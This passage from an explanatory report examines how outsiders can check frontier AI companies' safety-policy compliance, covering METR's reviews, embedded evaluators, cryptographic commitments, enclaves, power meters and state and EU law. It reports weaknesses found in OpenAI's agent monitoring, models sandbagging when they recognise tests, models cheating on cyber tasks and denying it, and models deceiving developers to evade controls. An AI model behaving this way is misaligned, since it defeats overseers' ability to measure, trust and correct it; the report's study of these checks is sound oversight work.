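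METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a negative one. A negative response probably meant that the model couldn't do the work. If so, the mistake helped Anthropic's case. We can't tell from one mistake whether the company leans towards convenient readings (Explanation B) or was careless (Explanation D), but a reader who had only Anthropic's summary couldn't have noticed it.

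METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

The review of 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the danger that a misaligned model might sabotage sensitive work. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling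 out misalignment".

Because this reassurance depends on the model not being capable enough to do much damage, it may not apply to the next model. The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, its monitoring looked weaker to them than it had from the public evidence.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during publication. Allowing criticism that it could have blocked is some evidence in Anthropic's favour. But a veto also makes published reviews as a whole harder to interpret, because outsiders might never hear about any that a company blocked.

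### Evidence the reviewers couldn't publish

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, reports that the team has six members, with company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR team's risk analysis. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

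METR published two results of its closer access on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but said those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

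This disagreement matters for compliance because some of Anthropic's duties depend on whether the company *concludes* that a model has crossed the threshold. METR's doubt gives outsiders a second opinion on a judgement that the policy leaves to Anthropic, but it doesn't prove a breach, since a company can reach a mistaken conclusion in good faith.

The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

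That is a reasonable ground for secrecy, and a safety-minded company and a company protecting its profits would both have it. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. This is a serious limitation because METR says that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be read in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to put it together. Another expert might look at the same evidence and disagree with METR.

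### OpenAI's reviewers

METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, and OpenAI has since let in reviewers for other purposes. After a three-week exercise, Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its own AI agents had several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR had not evaluated those safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026).

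In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. The pilot that followed, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, admits four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.
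- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Goodfire will analyse the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees. OpenAI says the pilot meets its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a separate pledge by AI companies to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, so OpenAI may have met its commitments under the Accord without delivering what Altman promised.

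Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. A more restrictive term bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

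OpenAI reasonably wants this because an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong. But reviewers often discover through conversations with staff that the written record is incomplete, and this rule gives the company some control over those conversations. Apollo can at least say when OpenAI has declined to attest and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential to the arrangement.

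These assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. An assessor might find a breach of the Preparedness Framework, but none of the four has the job of checking that policy clause by clause. Outsiders could learn a good deal about OpenAI's models from the pilot and still not know whether the company waited for its test results before a launch.

### What an index can see from outside

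For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, expert graders assess each company from the outside, using its public documents and any answers it gives to a questionnaire. The index's criticism in summer 2026 that the safety policies had "weak teeth" was based on this evidence. SaferAI's scores and the study of the White House commitments also relied on public documents.

An index can cover companies that admit no reviewers, apply the same questions to all of them, and be repeated every year. It is a good way to find out whether a promised document exists and what it commits the company to. But its graders would see only that Anthropic had published a survey and described its monitoring, without seeing the missing survey response or the withheld examples.

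Indexes and inside reviews can therefore rank companies differently without either being wrong. A company that invites reviewers gives its critics more information. If METR publishes ten criticisms of Anthropic and none of a company that never let it in, the difference is mostly due to access. Giving credit for openness in an index corrects for this a little, but graders still have to decide how much that credit should count against what the reviewers found.

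### How many decisions should a reviewer check?

A reviewer with full access still can't read everything. Suppose Harrow made thousands of decisions under its policy last year, from exempting customers from a filter to signing off an exam, and that 5% of them breached it. A reviewer who picks 10 at random has a 95% chance of finding each one in order, so the chance of finding at least one breach is

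1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

or about 40%. The reviewer would more likely than not see nothing wrong. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a breach, the reviewer has to check n decisions, where 0.95^n is no more than 0.05. That requires 59.

| Decisions checked | Chance of finding at least one breach, if 5% are breaches |
|---|---|
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 59 | 95% |

By the same arithmetic, a small sample with no breaches proves little. If all ten decisions are in order, the reviewer can rule out only breach rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence.

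These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every breach. If vague wording or poor records cause the reviewer to miss half of them, the chance of finding at least one among ten decisions falls to about 22%, and the number of decisions needed for a 95% chance rises to 119.

Random sampling also works badly for rare decisions. If Harrow launched 20 models last year and broke its policy on one of them, a reviewer would have to examine 19 of the 20 launches to have a 95% chance of finding the violation. With so few launches, the reviewer should check them all and sample only routine matters, such as filter exemptions and test logs.

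If a company breaks its policy only under pressure, its breaches will cluster in a few places. Suppose Harrow made 200 decisions in a year, and its only 10 breaches were among the 20 decisions it made in the last week before a launch. A reviewer who checked ten decisions drawn at random from the whole year would have about a 41% chance of finding a breach. A reviewer who drew ten from that final week would almost certainly find one. The second sample couldn't be used to estimate Harrow's overall breach rate, but the reviewer would learn much more from it about whether the policy holds under pressure.

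Whichever method the reviewer uses, Harrow must not choose the sample or learn in advance which files the reviewer will open. A company that picks the ten decisions to be reviewed can appear fully compliant, however often it breaches its policy, as long as it has ten decisions that followed it.

### Are the reviewers independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also first proposed frontier safety policies, so it has a stake in their reputation.

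Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include independence and exclude anyone who holds shares in the company. OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR's record is stronger evidence of independence than these rules. It publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence in May and October, in terms that an evaluator anxious to please would have softened. But METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk both times, and nobody knows what would happen to its access if it disagreed.

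Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, while METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent, at least until a law requires the audits. Publicity gives METR some protection, because if Anthropic withdrew its access soon after a harsh review, people would notice and conclude that the review was the reason. A company could more easily keep the reviewers but limit what they see.

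Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Since OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and two colleagues, for reasons the two sides dispute, other employees may be more careful about what they tell METR.

### Leaks, costs and false assurance

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists information security risks, cost and damage to reputation among the drawbacks of a review, and suggests that practices from other industries can reduce them. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that illustrate the security risk. Attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026, and in May tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

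Companies can reduce this risk by having reviewers work on site with company equipment, as METR does at Anthropic. This makes the reviewers somewhat less independent, because the company controls the machines and could see what the reviewers look up.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Apollo's pilot takes 24 person-months of work, plus the time of the OpenAI staff who assist, which costs little compared with training a frontier model. The same work could burden a smaller company, which is a good reason to ask more of the most advanced developers, as AVERI does with its levels.

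False assurance is harder to deal with. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, says the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't yet make structured claims about loss of control that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A company may also have unintentionally trained its models to do well on the tests. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, likewise reports that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

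Cotra's objection applies mainly to reviews of risk. A reviewer can establish that a test took place on 1 March and a launch on 3 March without a mature science of misalignment. She wants companies to publish the evidence itself so that other researchers can debate it, because standards can't develop from judgements nobody else can inspect. The redactions in METR's November assessment show how far current practice is from this. Because of them, readers learn much less from METR's agreement that the risk is low than from its reasons for agreeing.

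A compliance review can also mislead if the policy is weak. An honest reviewer would have found that Harrow followed its policy when it released its dangerous model with a score of 91, and Harrow could have advertised that finding. The GovAI paper treats whether a policy is adequate as a question for a separate review, and AVERI's broader audits would measure a company against outside standards as well as its own.

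Even a reviewer who may only check compliance can show that a policy requires little, by stating for each clause what evidence would have counted as a breach. If Harrow had promised only to "consider appropriate measures", the reviewer would have to write "none", and readers could see that Harrow had complied with a clause it couldn't have breached.

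## What can be checked without taking the company's word?

An invited reviewer usually sees more than anyone else outside a company, but the company decides whether to invite one. Some technical checks need less cooperation, and a few need none. They range from saved copies of web pages, which anyone can use today, to power meters, which could reveal an undeclared training run but have been tested only in laboratories and simulations.

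### Saved copies of policies

A company can change a policy on its website without telling anyone. Outsiders who kept no copy of the old version can look for one in the Internet Archive, which saves dated copies of web pages. The Midas Project's Watchtower also logs edits that companies didn't announce.

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of the twelve companies' policies. Nine times, a company had replaced a file without giving it a new version label, and two of those replacements made material changes. Zhu then traced individual commitments from one version to the next and checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn what had changed and in which direction. Of the 392 material changes in revisions with a published account, 64% failed this test: the account left out 30% entirely, and for another 34% it mentioned the subject without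 explaining the change.

About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were worse at identifying changes that weakened commitments than changes that strengthened them. Google DeepMind, for example, dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold for accelerating AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 failed the test for 58 of 86 changes. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

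The 64% figure is less reliable than it looks. Zhu wrote the coding rules and settled the disputes, and the other coders were all versions of Claude, which one of the companies makes. The coders often disagreed about whether an account had explained a change or only mentioned it. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment is more reliable, because it held up when different models did the coding.

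Tracking software can record an edit on the day it happens, but someone still has to work out what the edit means. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) noted on 5 September that several links to system cards had disappeared from an OpenAI page and that a "Load more" button had appeared. The links may have moved behind the button.

### Testing the released product

Anyone with an account can test whether a model's safeguards work, and governments can do this on a larger scale. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model and before the company was due to publish the weights. The British and American testing institutes found that the safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3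 completes simulated network attack*.

Tests like these can expose a missing or weak safeguard, so they are useful for checking promises about deployment, but they are a poor way to check whether the company ran its own tests before launch. They also help only where there is a policy to compare the results with. For example, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", but METR's index lists no safety policy for Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI.

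Public results on American models have become harder to get. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes an instruction to the American institute to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found in November that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The claim about publishing is slightly overstated, since NIST was still inviting comments on the institute's draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally, which makes the institute a less independent check. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House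 also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August without publishing it.

### Is it the model the company tested?

A company could test one model and sell another. It might compress the model to save money, or update it without repeating the tests. Outsiders can look for such a switch by comparing the answers they receive with those of the model the company says it is running.

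Outsiders often can't tell from a model's answers alone which version a company is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to distinguish answers from full and compressed versions of the same model, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Tests that use the probabilities a model gives to each word are stronger, but some companies don't reveal those probabilities. A provider can also recognise a well-known test question and send it to the genuine model.

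The company TokenRhythm Technologies describes a more sensitive method in *API-TAIL* (2026). The tester runs a copy of the claimed model and calculates how surprising each word of an answer is to it. The score for an answer is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider may have changed a setting, such as how randomly the model chooses words, which shifts all the scores together. The method corrects for that shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than an honest provider would normally produce, the test reports a substitution.

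An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% across 26 apparently honest services. When one answer in ten came from a different model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting it never detected the substitution when a tenth of the answers came from the previous release of the same model. That is a serious weakness for checking a safety policy, because the most likely dispute is over whether a company has updated a model without announcing it.

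The test also needs a copy of the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude or Gemini. Outsiders can still compare two sets of answers. Someone who had saved a few hundred answers from Google's updated Deep Think on 12 February could have compared them with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same mode a week later. A close match would have weakly supported Gallagher's inference that the two were the same model, because such comparisons often miss small differences.

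### Fixing a record in advance

A company can use a hash function such as SHA-256 to prove that a document existed on a certain date without showing it to anyone. The function turns any file into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make two different files that give the same string. Even a small edit changes the whole string, so the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "hello world" begins b94d27b9.

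The fictional Harrow AI could use this for its pathogen exam:

1. On 1 March, Harrow writes down its plan: 100 questions, ten attempts at each, and a limit of 95. It adds a long random number to the file and publishes the hash.
2. On 8 March, the model scores 91. Harrow writes down the result with a new random number and publishes that hash too.
3. On 15 March, Harrow launches the model.
4. On 1 June, Harrow gives both files to a reviewer, who computes the hashes and compares them with the published ones.

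If the hashes match, the reviewer knows that Harrow had fixed its plan by 1 March and had written down a score of 91 a week before launch. If Harrow had since changed the limit to 98, the first hash wouldn't match. If the exam has only 101 possible scores, then without the random numbers, anyone who knew the format of the result file could hash all 101 versions and find the one that matched.

A matching hash doesn't show that the result is true. *MathLedger* (2026) uses SHA-256 to make changes to records of computer experiments detectable, and it states that this does not validate correctness, safety or legal compliance. Harrow could also write several plans, publish a hash of each, and later reveal only the most convenient one. A public log makes this harder if every entry includes the hash of the one before it and Harrow must eventually reveal every plan it logged. If Harrow deleted or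 altered an old entry, the hash in the next one would no longer match.

This method could make Anthropic's 30-day deadline checkable. Anthropic could publish a hash of its determination the day it makes one, then release the document later with the risk analysis, so outsiders could check when the 30 days began. Publishing a hash only when there is a determination would reveal that something had happened, so it would be better to publish one every week, including weeks with nothing to report.

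### Tests in sealed hardware

Outside testers often want to hide their questions from the company, so that it can't train a model on them, while the company wants to hide its model's weights from the testers. A secure enclave can protect both. It is part of a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. In a step called attestation, the chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, so that each side can confirm what the enclave will do before sending it anything secret.

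In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that runs a test inside an enclave and publishes a signed record linking hashes of the model and the test to the score. A customer's enclave can later check that it has loaded the same model. This would address doubts about whether the test produced the stated score and whether the company is serving the model it tested.

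The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran a small, compressed version of Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip without an enclave. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it leaves out the extra cost of the enclave. They expect that graphics chips with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times.

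By November 2026, a test of this kind had worked on a commercial model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026) ran private questions from MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with an Nvidia H100 chip. AVERI's staff encrypted the questions and evaluated the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of private questions. Citing earlier measurements by Nvidia, Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%. They say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

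The pilot still required trusting Google. The company supplied the model and the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Some of its code was proprietary, so the testers couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this arrangement. The pilot also ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single chip, while the largest models would need enclaves that span many chips.

Attestation could also help verify promises about safeguards. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses it to prove that a stated safety program is running. A company could prove this about its biological-weapons filter, but the proof wouldn't show how many dangerous requests the filter lets through.

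### Looking for undeclared training

A promise to halt development is the hardest kind to check from outside, because a company can train a model without releasing anything. But training uses thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and it leaves a pattern in the power supply.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates verification into checking that declared computing was used as claimed and checking that no computing went undeclared. The inspectors in Iraq did the equivalent of the first but missed the second. The paper describes six largely independent ways to check: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues think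 a determined cheat could get round the technical methods until much more research is done.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five seconds of readings, they could distinguish training, ordinary use of a model, and other computing with 97% accuracy. When they disguised training by making small updates between stretches of ordinary use, the method detected 48–88% of it, or at least 98% with an added rule based on a brief dip in power. The chip can report its own power use without a probe, but an operator who controls the software could fake those readings.

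*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies the use of a single power meter for a whole site, because putting a probe on every chip would be impractical. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with them. The method tracks this rhythm even when the rhythm drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training that the operator didn't try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

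The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each cycle, hid training from up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of runs. In small experiments, the disguised training also needed 93–267% more computing to reach the same result. Kimpson and colleagues haven't yet tested the method at a real data centre.

Even a perfect meter would show only that a site was training something. A large developer trains models all the time, so the meter would be much better for checking a promise to stop all training at a site than a promise to stop training one dangerous model. An outsider would also need to know that the site existed and get permission to install the meter.

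### What the tools miss

Much of this checking depends on customers' access to a model, so it doesn't cover internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal deployment produces no signals that outsiders can observe. A power meter might show that Harrow's chips were busy, but not that Harrow had skipped its risk assessment.

The tools also can't show whether a decision about a threshold was sound. An enclave can certify a score of 91, but not that 95 was the right limit. To judge that, critics need to know how the company reached its conclusion, but *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) describes the methods behind claims of low risk as typically vague.

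A certified score can be misleading if the testers didn't try hard. Suppose Harrow's model scores 91 with one attempt at each question and 97 with ten attempts and a search tool. Both scores are genuine, and Harrow could certify whichever it preferred. Publishing a hash of the test plan before testing helps a little, because a reviewer can later check how much effort Harrow had planned. The reviewer still needs enough expertise to recognise a weak plan.

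Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of test awareness was measured. If Harrow's model recognised the test and deliberately scored 60, the enclave would certify that score. Researchers can try to suppress test awareness by altering a model's internal activity, but this requires access to the weights. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that reducing overall test awareness is not a reliable goal, because different thoughts about being tested affect behaviour differently.

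Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. A signed record of such a test would prove that the score was authentic but would not reveal the cheating, so someone would still have to read what the model did.

### Which check fits which clause?

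The table pairs common clauses with the best check available in December 2026. Where a technical check can't cover the decision, a human-led review is still the best option.

| Clause in a policy | Best available check | Access needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every revision and explain it | Compare dated, hashed copies | None; usable now | Why the company made the change |
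| Publish a system card at launch | Compare the dates of archived pages | None; usable now | Whether the card is accurate |
| Finish testing before launch | Hashes of the plan and result, published before launch and opened later | Company must take part; the cryptography is ready | Whether the result is true and the testers tried hard |
| Stay below a capability threshold | Private test in a secure enclave | Company must load the model; pilot on one small commercial model | Whether the threshold is right and the model behaved normally |
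| Keep misuse safeguards on a released model | Repeated testing through a customer account | Public access; usable now | Attacks the testers didn't try |
| Reassess a model after a material change | Statistical comparison of its answers | Weights for the best tests; saved answers for weaker ones | Small updates, and whether a change was material |
| Assess models used inside the company | Human-led review, with weekly hashes to fix the dates | Company records and staff | Models or decisions left out of the records |
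| Protect weights from theft | Human-led security review | Company systems and staff | Weaknesses the reviewers don't find |
| Halt training | Power meter at the data centre | Physical access; tested only in simulation | Which model is training, and any undisclosed sites |

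## What does the law require, and who can compel the evidence?

Governments can sometimes make a company hand over the log of an internal test. Customers and the general public cannot, although they can probe released models and save old web pages. Since January 2026, new laws have made parts of some safety policies legally binding, and officials have begun to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic under much older laws against misleading the public.

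### California's duty to follow one's own policy

California was the first state to require AI companies to publish a safety policy and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill.

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with billions in investment but few sales could therefore train an equally capable model without being subject to those duties.

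SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the internal use of its models. The company decides where the thresholds lie and which safeguards they trigger.

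The words "comply with" in SB 53 make the biggest difference because they legally require a large developer to follow its own framework. When the fictional Harrow AI launched its model two weeks before an outside trial ended, it broke its own rule but no law. If Harrow were a large developer and had put that rule in its SB 53 framework, the launch would be a violation, even if it was due to carelessness and the model turned out to be harmless. The penalty would depend on how severe the violation was.

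SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their framework. The ban does not apply if the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. If a spokesperson sincerely repeated a false claim without checking it, the statement might be in good faith but not reasonable.

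SB 53's ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk could matter for companies with two safety policies. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking its separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy isn't in itself a violation. But the ban, as worded, applies to statements about either document, so a false claim to have followed the voluntary policy could be illegal.

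Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. If Harrow earned $10 billion a year, it would take in $1 million every 53 minutes. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so skipping a test before 12 launches might count as one violation or 12.

### What California's officials get to see

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the catastrophic risk assessments the company made under its framework, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

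This duty is relevant to the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI published no assessment of loss of control for three releases in 2026. If OpenAI made such assessments under its framework, it had to publish a summary and the results by the time of each release. If it made none, the dispute is over whether the framework committed it to do so. OpenAI says it is confident it complied with the law.

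Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. The companies write these summaries themselves, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law. When a company redacts a published document, it must keep the unredacted version for five years, but SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to inspect it.

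SB 53 also does not require an outside audit. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) rated the law's accountability provisions "vague", partly because of this omission.

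Under SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, defined as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model could break out of its test environment and hack another company without clearly fitting any of these categories.

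In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, California Governor Newsom asked officials to consider widening the definition of the incidents companies must report to cover loss-of-control incidents that companies had recently disclosed. Wider reporting would solve only part of the problem because, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence companies must keep. A company could report an incident on time but no longer have the logs an investigator would need to check the report.

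### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She had objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Morrison Foerster puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

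New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours to the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's attorney general can also enforce some duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office within the department will have authority to write rules. That authority may be New York's most useful addition, because it may let the office ask for more detail when companies' documents are too vague to check.

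Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Neither California nor New York has such a requirement. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini says the framework and audit duties take effect later. Another firm, Latham & Watkins, says the audit requirement starts in January 2028. It also reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the Illinois attorney general can pursue.

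Illinois law will therefore require roughly the same audits that Anthropic has promised to commission voluntarily. The company will still hire the auditor, so the usual doubts about independence remain, but it can't cancel future audits after a harsh one.

California has prepared for audits but does not require them. A new law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Another new law, AB 1405, sets up a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Governor Newsom's September order told officials to publish the application criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027.

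### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers to obtain evidence. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Since August 2025, these companies have had to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. CSIS notes that the European rules cover societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation, that American state laws leave out.

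The Act states these duties in general terms. A Code of Practice gives the details, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. Signatories must adopt a safety and security framework, implement it, and write a report on each model it covers. They give both to the EU's AI Office, normally without the redactions they may make for the public. Meta chose not to sign in 2025, but companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

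For the first year the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has had four main powers:

- Under Article 91, it can demand a company's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and can request access to the model and its source code.
- Under Article 93, it can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
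- Under Article 101, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fines also apply to companies that withhold access or supply misleading information. If Harrow's turnover were €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. The threat of a fine gives Harrow a much better reason to answer a difficult question than a request from a journalist or METR does.

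The Commission could use these powers to resolve the dispute over OpenAI's missing loss-of-control assessments by reading the company's model reports and checking their dates. But it must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public might learn only whether it took action. The AI Act also doesn't make outside evaluation compulsory in every case, so outside scrutiny depends heavily on how often the Commission chooses to check.

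### When a false safety claim is deceptive

A company can also get into legal trouble over a policy that no law required it to publish. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

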